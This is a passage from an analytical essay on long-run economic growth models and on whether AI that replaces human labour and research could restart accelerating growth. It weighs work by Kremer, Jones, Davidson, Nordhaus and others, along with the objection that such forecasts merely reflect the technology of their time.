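With only capital responding, growth accelerates if φ is above −0.5. Both estimates from modern research data are far below that.

At φ = 0 the condition still holds, but only if research effort rises in step with output. If output doubles while the population stays the same, wages roughly double, so the same share of output pays for no more researchers than before. More equipment may help them, but if research depends mainly on people, effort stays roughly constant and growth slows for any φ below 1.

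This explains why acceleration stopped, but income per person in the leading economies kept growing at around 2% a year, partly because technical progress no longer had to support a larger population. With a land share of one-third, a 1% improvement in technology once fed about 3% more people at the same income. If only capital responds, and its share is one-third, the same improvement raises income per person by 1.5%.

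Technology also had to improve steadily, by about 1.3% a year for incomes to rise by 2% a year. At Bloom's φ of −2.1, research effort had to grow 3.1 times as fast as technology, or about 4% a year. No leading economy's population grew that quickly for long in the twentieth century, so the rest of the growth had to come from a rising share of people working in research and from the growth of research abroad.

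### If population shrinks

Many countries now have fertility well below replacement. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is almost 30% smaller than the one before, which comes to a decline of about 1% a year. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones, whose research equation Kremer adopted, worked out how such a decline would affect economic growth.

Suppose the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year forever. Next year's research effort is 99% of today's, the following year's is about 98%, and so on. The total never exceeds 100 years of research at today's level, however long people survive. If technology now improves by 1% a year and φ = 0, each year's worth of research at today's level adds 1% of today's technology level, so technology can at most double.

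For other values of φ, with λ = 1, the limit is

final technology / present technology = (1 + (1−φ) · g/η)^(1/(1−φ))

where *g* is the present growth rate of technology and η is the rate at which population shrinks. With both at 1%, Bloom's φ of −2.1 gives a factor of 1.6. Even if ideas never get harder to find (φ = 1), the limit is a factor of 2.7.

Jones called this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero. If the population grows instead, incomes can rise forever under the same equations. In a version of the model where families choose how many children to have, Jones found that a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate can become stuck on the declining path.

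The result depends on fertility staying below replacement indefinitely, and nobody can forecast family size centuries ahead. The implications for this century are more secure. If population falls by 1% a year, the number of researchers halves in about 70 years unless a larger share of people go into research. Growth is therefore very unlikely to accelerate again this century from human population alone, and 2% growth is harder to sustain than most people assume.

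### A refuted model or a broken link

The model appears to have failed, since it predicted ever-faster population growth and growth slowed. Its equation had no term for falling fertility, and its good fit to two thousand years of estimates gave no warning that the trend was about to end. That should worry anyone who trusts a similar fit to GWP, because the older GWP figures depend mainly on population estimates.

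The alternative is that only one link in the feedback broke. More people still produced more ideas and ideas still raised output, but rising incomes no longer led people to have more children. This reading has some independent support, because surveys and birth registers show directly that fertility fell. If the other links held, incomes should then have risen instead of population, and steady progress should have required a growing research effort, both of which happened. Those who defend the equation alone, without the theory behind it, cannot explain the break this way.

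The timing fits less well. Davidson dated the break in the leading economies to about 1880, yet world output grew more than twice as fast in the 1960s as it had then. Growth slowed in the 1970s, too soon for the worldwide fall in births to have caused a shortage of inventors, because a child born in 1970 would not have become a researcher until the 1990s. Postwar rebuilding, catch-up by poorer countries and the expansion of research can explain the late acceleration, and the fading of the first two can explain the slowdown. These explanations are plausible, but none comes from the feedback between population and ideas.

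Demographers had the general idea behind the break from hyperbolic growth well before 1960. Warren Thompson described falling death rates followed by falling birth rates in 1929, and Frank Notestein developed this into a theory in 1945. Von Foerster and colleagues left it out of their 1960 forecast. Kremer included it in his 1993 model by assuming that population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with income in rich ones, but by then the population growth rate had peaked more than twenty years earlier.

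Part of the break in Kremer's version still follows from his original assumptions, so it is more than an ad hoc fix. Income per person grows at the growth rate of technology minus (1−a) times the growth rate of population, where 1−a is land's share. Population growth has a ceiling because women can have only so many children. If the ceiling is 3% a year and land's share is one-third, incomes must start to rise continuously once technology improves by more than 1% a year. Accelerating technology was therefore bound to end the Malthusian economy at some point. Kremer relied on evidence he already had to determine how people would respond to the extra income. If richer families had kept having as many children as they could, population growth would have stayed near its ceiling instead of falling.

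The second reading is better supported, but it makes the theory less useful for forecasting. It allows a link to fail for reasons outside the model, and the growth record can't be used to predict when that will happen or whether another link will fail next. The record also doesn't show that anything could replace the missing people. The suggestion that AI could do so came decades after population growth peaked, so it needs separate evidence about what machines can contribute to production and research.

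## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Growth stopped accelerating when extra output no longer led to extra people. The proposed way to restart it is to turn extra output into machines that do the work those people would have done. In the growth equations, this works if AI takes over enough human work, and most of the dispute is about how much is enough.

### AI workers in place of population growth

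Davidson imagined Google announcing robots that could do any human job at a lower cost. Total labour would then be human labour plus robot labour, and people could increase it by investing in more robots. More ideas would again lead to more output, more output to more workers, and more workers to more ideas.

The same change also makes investment more productive. Today, a country that keeps buying laptops eventually runs out of people to use them, and further laptops add nothing. AI could replace both the laptop and its user. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes artificial labour as labour-like in production and capital-like in accumulation, because it does a worker's job but its owners can buy more of it.

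Growth accelerates if λ > (1−φ)(1−*a*), where *a* is the share of production due to inputs that grow with output. AI would raise *a*. With λ = 1 and Bloom's φ of −2.1, *a* must be above about 0.68 (1 − 1/3.1) for growth to accelerate. The table uses shares of 0.4 for capital, 0.5 for labour and 0.1 for land.

| What grows with output | *a* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Capital only | 0.40 | −0.86 |
| Capital, and machines doing half of human work | 0.65 | −0.09 |
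| Capital, and machines doing 80% of human work | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Capital, and machines doing all human work | 0.90 | 0.69 |

On these figures, AI would have to take over work that earns about 56% of all wages before growth began to accelerate. The table assumes that each kind of work keeps its share of total spending however cheap AI makes it. Critics of the repair reject that assumption.

Replacing workers with machines would also make each idea raise output more. If the stock of machines grows in proportion to output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1/(1−*a*)%, which is 1.7% if *a* = 0.4 and 10% if *a* = 0.9. Growth would therefore rise even if ideas came no faster. In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate on its own, because machines could then build more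 machines.

How high the growth rate rises depends on the cost of those machines. Suppose they do all the work, people reinvest 20% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. If machines produce 40% of their value each year, roughly as capital does today, the economy grows by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Reaching 30% would require machines that produce 175% of their value each year, or reinvestment of almost 90% of output. Explosive growth therefore requires AI workers and robots that can do the work and are cheap compared with what they produce.

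### What AI would have to replace

Davidson concluded that explosive growth would require AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in making goods and services, doing research, and putting new technologies to use. These tasks include physical work such as building and nursing.

Automating research alone would probably not be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled an economy in which machines do all the research but people still make all the goods. Growth then accelerates only if φ is above zero. If capital contributes 40% of production, the threshold falls to about −0.67, still far above −2.1. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that automated research would speed up a transformation but might not cause one by itself.

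Davidson still expected full automation of research to lead to explosive growth, mainly because AI researchers could work on automating everything else. He also pointed out that φ varies between fields. Estimates are about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, so growth in the number of AI workers might accelerate even if growth in technology as a whole does not. The first argument is more convincing, but it assumes that more research can solve whatever prevents machines from doing the remaining work.

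The comparison with population growth fits some improvements in AI better than others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Greater efficiency works like population growth among automated researchers, but greater capability does not, because many weak researchers do not add up to a strong one. A model that ignores this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Kremer's model also gives everyone the same chance of inventing something, but a larger human population at least contains more exceptional people, while a million copies of one AI system do not add that variety.

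Automation also has to be financed, and part of today's investment comes from workers' savings, so AI that displaces workers could shrink the funds available for more AI. Edhan and Hellman define "automation breakaway" as the point where savings from the income of capital and artificial labour can finance further automation without workers' savings. They set out the conditions for reaching that point but do not estimate when it will come.

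### Davidson's estimate

Davidson asked whether economics gives good reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century. He examined models of very long-run growth, in which population rises with output, and models built to explain steady modern growth. He found that in both kinds, growth typically becomes explosive if machines can substitute well enough for workers. This happens even in some models that fix the rate of technical progress in advance.

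Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, which he put above 30%, by the probability that explosive growth follows, which he put above one in three. The 10% is a lower bound, and he gave his own estimate in an appendix as about 30%.

The two factors rest on different evidence. For the first, he drew on a survey of AI researchers and on forecasts that put the chance of human-level AI by 2080 at 15% to 70%. AI has improved quickly since 2021, which raises the first factor but has little effect on the second. Someone now certain that AI will be able to replace human workers would still get a probability of only a little over one-third from his minimum figures, because of uncertainty about obstacles in the economy.

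Some readers of Davidson's drafts disagree with parts of his argument. Garfinkel doubts that growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution, which Davidson listed as an open question. Charles Jones, who also commented on the report, agrees that full automation could make growth explode, but has since argued that the last tasks still done by humans would delay this for decades.

### Models of AI that speeds up AI research

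Much of the work since 2025 concerns a narrower feedback loop, in which AI helps develop better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this loop could produce a century of technical progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are similar in size, total research effort should grow far faster.

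Whether that is enough depends on how much harder ideas become to find. If technology normally improves by 1.3% a year and φ is −2.1, fitting a century of progress into ten years requires research effort to average about 140 times today's level. If AI research labour matched the human research workforce and then grew tenfold a year, it would pass that level in just over two years. The forecast is therefore consistent with steeply diminishing returns, as long as AI can do every part of a researcher's job.

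*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops, one in which progress in one field of research helps other fields and another in which higher output funds more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The model needs little automation outside software, but it assumes that AI can do all software research.

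Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead asked whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Their calculation has three parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in research effort brings about a 1% increase in efficiency.
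- Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises the index by about 6.5 points.
- Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to accelerate without outside help.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive over a period in which the models gained about 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. However, this is an average from early 2025 to mid-2026, and the benefit per point seems to be rising. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the latest figure would be about 17%, above the threshold. The estimate is therefore good evidence against an acceleration of this kind over the whole period, but weak evidence about the next few years.

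Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the feedback could make AI better at AI research without making it much better at other work. AI may improve at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, long before it improves at tasks that require judgement. AI progress could then accelerate while GWP growth barely changed.

Two other papers question how far the feedback can go. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies how long each round of the loop takes, from one AI system to its improved successor. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and capability stays finite however much each round adds. Ord concludes that the default outcome is growth that is faster than exponential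 but has no singularity, which could still be explosive.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions whether λ stays constant. The usual models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even with billions of them. But researchers can work in parallel only if the problem divides into separate useful tasks, so λ should eventually fall. With *a* = 0.9 and φ = −2.1, acceleration continues until λ drops below 0.31, which leaves a wide margin. The essay therefore predicts a delay but concludes that automated research would still probably produce a technological explosion.

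### Tasks that stay human

Aghion, Jones and Jones raised the most important objection to the repair. If production requires many different tasks, growth may depend on the ones that are hardest to improve. Machines made farming far more efficient, for example, but people did not want endlessly more food, so food's share of spending fell, and further improvements in farming now add little to total output.

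Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks *weak links* and calculate how much they matter. Let σ measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of spending, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

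(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (one-third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of spending | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, AI that did all the world's cognitive work instantly and without limit would raise output by less than a fifth. The earlier assumption that each kind of work keeps its share of spending no longer holds. Spending shifts towards the remaining human tasks, so *a* falls and the acceleration condition can fail even after AI has taken over most jobs.

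The formula understates the gain because it assumes displaced workers stay idle. If those who did cognitive work moved to the remaining human jobs and were equally good at them, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. In the 95% case, if people do all the remaining work and labour earned 60% of income beforehand, about twelve times as many people could do that work, and output would rise about 43-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

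This supports one of Davidson's replies to the objection, which is that growth could be explosive for a while even if some tasks always need people. A 43-fold increase is enough for about 14 years of growth at 30% a year. He also argued that businesses might reorganise to avoid the remaining human tasks, and that AI could help to automate them. He doubted that a lasting preference for human carers or priests would hold back growth by itself, because a country where people did not share it could grow faster and gain power over the others.

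Jones and Tonetti also modelled automation over time. If machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In both cases automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but the weak links slow this process.

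The inputs to these projections are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Both projections also extrapolate from past rates of automation, so they cannot cover an AI that learns most jobs within a few years. Bayesian Investor objects on similar grounds in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), arguing that automation will come sooner than the paper allows. The post reports 13% growth by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%.

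*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links, the tasks that limit output even when others are done much faster. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only once machines can do the vast majority of these tasks. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. That choice is less clearly a human task than it was, since AI systems now help plan research as well as carry it out. The weak-link objection is strongest for physical work and for jobs where customers want a person.

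### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, also thought that growth depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they can do so easily, capital takes a growing share of income and growth keeps rising. In one simulation, where the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, better computers eventually stop raising growth because other inputs become scarce.

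He looked for signs of an approaching singularity, defined as growth above 20% a year, in American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, slowly |
| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | No |
| Is information technology a growing share of capital? | Yes, slowly |
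| Do official statistics hide rapid productivity growth? | No sign of it outside information technology |

Even the two positive results implied that a singularity was many decades away. In the simulation, growth passed 20% when capital's share of income reached 80%, which would happen around 2100 if the share kept rising as fast as it had recently been rising. Jones and Tonetti's more recent figures for private business show capital's share rising from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, a pace that would not reach 80% until around 2120. The published version, Nordhaus (2021), has seven tests, and according to Davidson five of them point away from explosive growth.

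Davidson accepted the tests as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not against it in the second half of the century. The tests would detect an acceleration caused by machines gradually replacing workers, and they are good evidence that none had begun by 2015. They give little warning of a technology that only later becomes able to replace workers. An elasticity measured while machines could do only some human jobs may also be a poor guide to what happens when machines can do nearly all of them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, different tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but within each task a good enough machine can replace a person completely.

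### Experiments, energy and land

AI systems that do research may produce more ideas than anyone can test. Drug trials take years because patients take years to respond, and particle physics requires expensive machines, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in such fields. AI research also depends on experiments, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on computing power and training data could slow it.

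How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power on experiments and the rest on final training runs. They also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research.

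If thinking accounts for half the cost of research and experiments for the other half, the weak-links formula implies that infinitely productive thinkers would double research output at σ = 0.5 but raise it by only 35% at σ = 0.3. Either would be a one-off gain. To restore the feedback, AI would also have to keep making experiments cheaper or more informative, for example by choosing them better.

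Land and energy limit growth differently. A land share of 0.1 does not stop the acceleration, since fixed inputs can account for up to 0.32 of production even at Bloom's φ. But if other inputs are poor substitutes for land, its share will rise as the economy grows. The energy needed for a task can fall, as it has in computing, where Nordhaus estimated that the energy per calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers. The energy needed to smelt metal or move goods has not fallen nearly as fast.

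The size of the problem depends on how far the economy must expand. With *B* = 0.69, the economy must reach 28 times its present size for growth to rise from 3% to 30%. If full automation first raised growth to 10% by letting machines multiply, the economy would then need to expand only fivefold to reach 30% growth. Davidson noted that some businesses already grow at 30% a year and that biological populations can grow faster, which suggests that such growth is physically possible. But a fast-growing business can buy materials and hire people from the rest of the economy, which the world economy as a whole cannot do. Davidson found the arguments on both sides inconclusive. He put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than one-half, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

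### How quickly organisations change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because its effects depend on how fast people and organisations can adopt it. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because owners had to redesign their factories around it.

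Company surveys support them so far. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. However, these answers mostly concern AI as a tool for existing staff, and a new company that used AI for nearly every job would have much less to reorganise.

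Davidson replied that the rewards for removing obstacles would be enormous and that a single country could be enough. That may be true in the long run, but a small country would take time to affect world growth. Suppose a country with 1% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. It would need about 20 years to produce half of world output, and even then GWP would be growing by only about 16% a year. The delay would be much shorter if a large economy such as the United States or China were the first to grow this fast. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect explosive growth later, but it does not rule out explosive growth unless every large economy is slow to adopt.

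### What the growth record adds

The long-run record supports one part of the argument that AI could restart the acceleration. As far as the old data can be trusted, growth accelerated while rising output led to a larger population, and it stopped accelerating after rising output no longer had that effect. This makes it more plausible that growth would accelerate again if rising output once more led to more workers and researchers.

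The recent models take almost none of their numbers from the historical record. Jones and Tonetti use data from American industries since 1950 and Bloom's estimates of research productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues use data from AI companies, so none of these results would change if every population estimate before 1900 were wrong. The record also cannot show that AI can fill the human role in invention, because people did all the inventing in the period it covers.

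A great deal of partial automation has already happened without accelerating growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had taken over no further tasks. Yet income per person grew steadily at about 2% a year. Davidson argues that the tasks machines could not do held back the rest, and that full automation would leave no such tasks. This explanation fits the evidence, but if it is right, we cannot use past automation to predict what full automation would do.

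The comparison with population growth is also weakest here. Each additional person could learn to farm, build, care for children, trade or invent, so a larger population increased the supply of every kind of human work, whereas more AI increases the supply only of the work that AI can do. Land was the only input that could run short as population grew in Kremer's model, but in an economy of AI workers, human labor for the tasks that still need a person can run short as well.

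## Whether the argument depends on AI being the technology of its time

The argument proposes restarting growth with AI, the most prominent technology of the 2020s. Critics may therefore suspect that it makes the mistake of projecting whatever technology leads at the time of the forecast.

### The charge

In a 2024 post on Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner argued that long-range predictions mostly reflect the time in which they are made. In the 1960s, after decades of rapid progress in transport, people imagined a twenty-first century of space travel, supersonic airliners and flying cars. In the 1970s they feared overpopulation and scarce resources, and around 2010 many expected a Chinese century. Sumner included today's fear of AI as another example. He thought these visions matched the conditions of their own time much better than they match conditions now, though he did not think all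 of them were wrong.

Nuclear power is a standard example. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted in 1954 that electricity would become "too cheap to meter", as Quartz recalls. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that eight experts later judged about 45% of these forecasts accurate, although Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected about 90–95% to be. The four worst-rated forecasts included mining and excavating with nuclear explosives, while the four best included widespread business use of computers. Both technologies were prominent in 1967, so a technology's prominence is weak evidence for or against a forecast about it.

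The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who forecast transformative AI to show how well past thinkers predicted the future. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), answered with scores for three science-fiction writers. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half of their long-range predictions right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky considered this comparison unfair to AI forecasters because the writers had put much less work into their predictions. The scores are also debatable. One reader noticed that Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years was scored as wrong, although the first person reached orbit in 1961.

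One of Sumner's readers gave a better reply, citing the chemist Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in the late nineteenth century how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, long before warming was in the news. Arrhenius based his estimate on the physics of gases, not on a fashionable trend. A forecast is less open to Sumner's charge if it rests on a mechanism that would work regardless of what people were worrying about at the time.

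### What the curve can support

Defenders of the argument reply that the growth pattern is older than computers and concerns the whole economy. This answers only part of the objection, because the argument concludes both that growth will accelerate again and that AI will be the cause. The growth curve bears only on the acceleration, since fitting it requires no information about computers or AI.

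The chance of an acceleration caused by AI is the chance of any acceleration multiplied by the chance that AI would be its cause. Counting past jumps per doubling of output gives roughly a 40% chance of an acceleration this century. If AI has an even chance of being the cause, the result is about 20%. The growth record doesn't show how likely AI is to be the cause. If anything, it is slight evidence against computers, because world growth has been slower since they became common than it was in the 1960s.

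People who fitted similar curves expected different things to follow. Von Foerster ran a laboratory for biological computing, yet he and his coauthors warned in 1960 of overcrowding rather than thinking machines. In 2001, Johansen and Sornette expected a change of regime around 2052 and suggested that it might be a severe recession, a society in balance with nature, or the colonisation of other planets. They also fitted a related curve to the Dow Jones share index and expected the index to reach 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020, which they said was close to the claims in popular investment books of the time. The index first closed above 36,000 in 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024.

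In June 1998 Hanson announced that the economy might move to a faster growth mode within about fifty years, without naming a technology that would cause it. The abstract he circulated in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000) didn't name one either. In the full paper, Hanson suggested possible causes only after making the extrapolation. Computer hardware was doubling in power every one to two years, some writers expected desktop computers to match the human brain in the mid-2020s, and others thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, could bring even faster growth. Hanson later favoured robots and AI. Treder, who was promoting nanotechnology, found in *Next Big Thing* (2005) that Hanson's curve fitted that technology. By 2020 Roodman thought AI was the most plausible cause of another growth explosion.

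Roodman recognized that growth models reflect their times too. Solow's model of steady growth, developed after the Depression and during the Cold War, offered hope that Western economies could keep getting richer. Writing in June 2020, Roodman suggested that his own unstable model might suit an age concerned with pandemics, ecological damage and AI. The same point applies to forecasts of steady growth. A forecast of 2% growth until 2100 assumes that the conditions in which economists came to expect such growth will continue. The worries that lead someone to build a model do not determine how well it fits the data.

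### Why AI and not another technology

The best reason to single out AI is that, in theory, it could restore the feedback that falling birth rates broke. That requires something that output can buy and that does what people do. Nuclear power and spaceflight never met this description. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, explained that even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for transporting it. A substitute for human minds would affect almost every product, because nearly all of them take human work.

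Several technologies could in principle restore this feedback. Karnofsky's essays on Cold Takes use the examples of digital people, AI that automates research, and an imaginary machine that copies people instantly. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson considered "uploads", computer simulations of particular human brains, which could also do physical work if they had good enough robot bodies. None of these is a language model like those prominent today. A large rise in birth rates would also restore the feedback, although the children would take about two decades to become workers.

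However, this reasoning depends on Kremer's account of why growth accelerated, and many historians emphasise energy instead. Someone in 1954 who drew that lesson from the industrial revolution would have looked for the next abundant source of energy and chosen atomic power. If several mechanisms fit the past, a forecaster who reasons from a mechanism can still wrongly expect a technology of the day to drive the next acceleration, by choosing the mechanism that favours it.

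Supporters can also point out that people singled out machine intelligence long before it was a large business. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, producing an "intelligence explosion". Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, modelled a similar process in a 1985 paper that Ord cites. Hanson's paper on machine intelligence dates from 1998, with a later version in 2001.

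But computing was already a leading technology when they wrote. Large companies were buying mainframes in 1965, and Good had worked with some of the earliest computers. He thought his machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. Hanson reported that by 1998 many enthusiasts expected economic growth to match or exceed the growth of computing power. Computing power was doubling about every two years, while consumption per person took 35 years to double. Hanson argued against the enthusiasts' expectation, which is a plain example of the era-technology error.

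Hanson reasoned that investors fund the most profitable projects first, so the growth rate depends on the return from the worst project still worth funding. A technology that improves only some projects barely changes that return. To cause very fast growth, a technology must raise the productivity of almost every kind of capital, and he thought none had yet done so. He estimated that the combined effect of all new technologies might bring fast growth in about 150 years.

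In 2004 a participant in the mailing-list thread *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* asked how this doubt fitted with Hanson's suggestion that uploads or some other computer technology could start a new growth mode. A reasonable answer is that a machine able to do any human job would be broad enough to meet his condition, because almost every investment needs workers, but a faster computer would not be. Whether AI qualifies depends on how much human work it can do, which people can find out only by studying AI.

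In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Christiano sketched what such an acceleration would look like. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to annual growth once it made up a tenth of output, and about ten points after another year or two. Checking for this pattern doesn't require estimates of ancient populations.

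Fast growth in one sector is not enough, though. Hanson warned that such sectors almost always slow down as they run into the limits of the wider economy. He found one possible exception in scientific journals, whose number had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took about a century to double in 1750, but it later sped up to roughly the same rate as journals. He tentatively suggested that organised science distinguished the industrial growth mode. But he identified it more than two centuries later, and a forecaster in 1750 would have had little reason to choose journals over other small, fast-growing activities.

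### Three strengths of conclusion

The strongest conclusion anyone draws from the long-run growth record is a dated forecast, such as Roodman's median of 2047. This kind of forecast doesn't refer to AI, so the objection that AI is just the technology of its time doesn't apply. But it is the hardest conclusion to defend on other grounds, because the dates move by decades when the data change and recent growth has been well below the curve.

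A more modest conclusion is that acceleration is more likely than the steady growth of recent decades suggests. Christiano had written that the "smart money" was on acceleration eventually continuing. When challenged in the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, he explained that he meant this was the most likely single outcome, not that any specific outcome was very likely. He thought there was a significant chance of acceleration during each doubling of output, but also that decades of slowing growth had made stagnation more likely. The modest conclusion doesn't require a smooth growth curve, since a history of separate jumps also supports it. But the chance of acceleration is hard to estimate because the result depends heavily on whether one counts past jumps per year or per doubling.

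Christiano drew an even weaker conclusion from the record about whether an explosion would come soon, which he summarized as "maybe, maybe not". He considered this an important change from the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. It also led him to mostly dismiss the argument that, because most centuries are not the most important one, this century is unlikely to be. Beyond that, he looked at what was happening in technology.

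Even this weak conclusion can matter a great deal. Suppose someone gives acceleration this century a 1% chance because growth has been steady. To reach 80%, they would need evidence about 400 times as likely if an acceleration is coming as if it is not. If they started at 20%, evidence 16 times as likely would be enough. The growth record can justify the higher starting estimate, but changing it from there requires evidence about AI itself.

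Davidson's conclusion that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century is about as strong. The growth models behind it show what would happen if AI could replace workers, but not whether it will.

Some recent work leaves out the long record. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) estimates world output per person in five scenarios, ranging from an intelligence explosion to human extinction, and calculates each as a departure from the trend in data that begin in 1950. Because the data start so late, any acceleration has to come entirely from assumptions about AI. Sumner's charge therefore applies more strongly to such scenarios than to the argument from long-run growth, although they avoid that argument's doubtful data.

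### How much Karnofsky's case depends on the history

Karnofsky explained on Cold Takes what he would change if better data showed that growth had not accelerated smoothly. He had used the history in three ways:

- **To extrapolate.** He would replace Roodman's curve with something like Hanson's growth modes, which also imply a dramatic acceleration this century but could put the point where growth hits fundamental limits in the twenty-second.
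- **To support growth theory.** The theoretical case for an explosion after full automation would stand, but the past would no longer help to confirm it.
- **To lower the burden of proof.** A history of jumps also answers sceptics who object that transformative AI would break a pattern of constant growth, though he thought it did so a little less well.

His best guess was that the data fitted accelerating growth reasonably well but ambiguously, and he allowed that perfect data might show a mixture of smooth acceleration and separate modes. His case depends mostly on the theory and on whether full automation is achievable. It is robust because it depends so little on the shape of the curve, but this also means the curve cannot add much support.

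### A singularity in the past

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in 2010 that the singularity has already happened. He identified it with the industrial revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and thought it was over by the end of 1918. That period, he wrote, had everything people expect of a future singularity. Technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, daily life changed beyond recognition, people became dependent on machines, and markets and bureaucracies served as vast, inhuman systems for processing information. He suggested that science fiction sets the singularity in the future because people are still dreaming about a change they have only half understood.

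DeLong (2013), who compiled the output series that Hanson used, agreed in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. He noted that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. He divided the change since then into two stages, 1750 to 1870 and 1870 to 2010. He thought these stages set the pattern of modern life, and that much of the history of the next two centuries will be about the rest of the world catching up.

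Shalizi's date of 1918 fits the change in how people lived better than it fits the growth record, since world output grew fastest decades later, in the 1950s and 1960s. DeLong's longer period includes that peak. If Shalizi and DeLong are right that the transition is essentially complete, the hyperbolic curve describes a single event, and extending it past the present is a mistake.

Neither gives a strong reason why there could not be another great change. A writer in 1700 could have said just as reasonably that the great change in human life was the invention of farming. The nineteenth century also weakens the case for distrusting forecasts based on the leading technology of the day, because a forecaster in 1830 who expected steam power to transform the economy would have been right.
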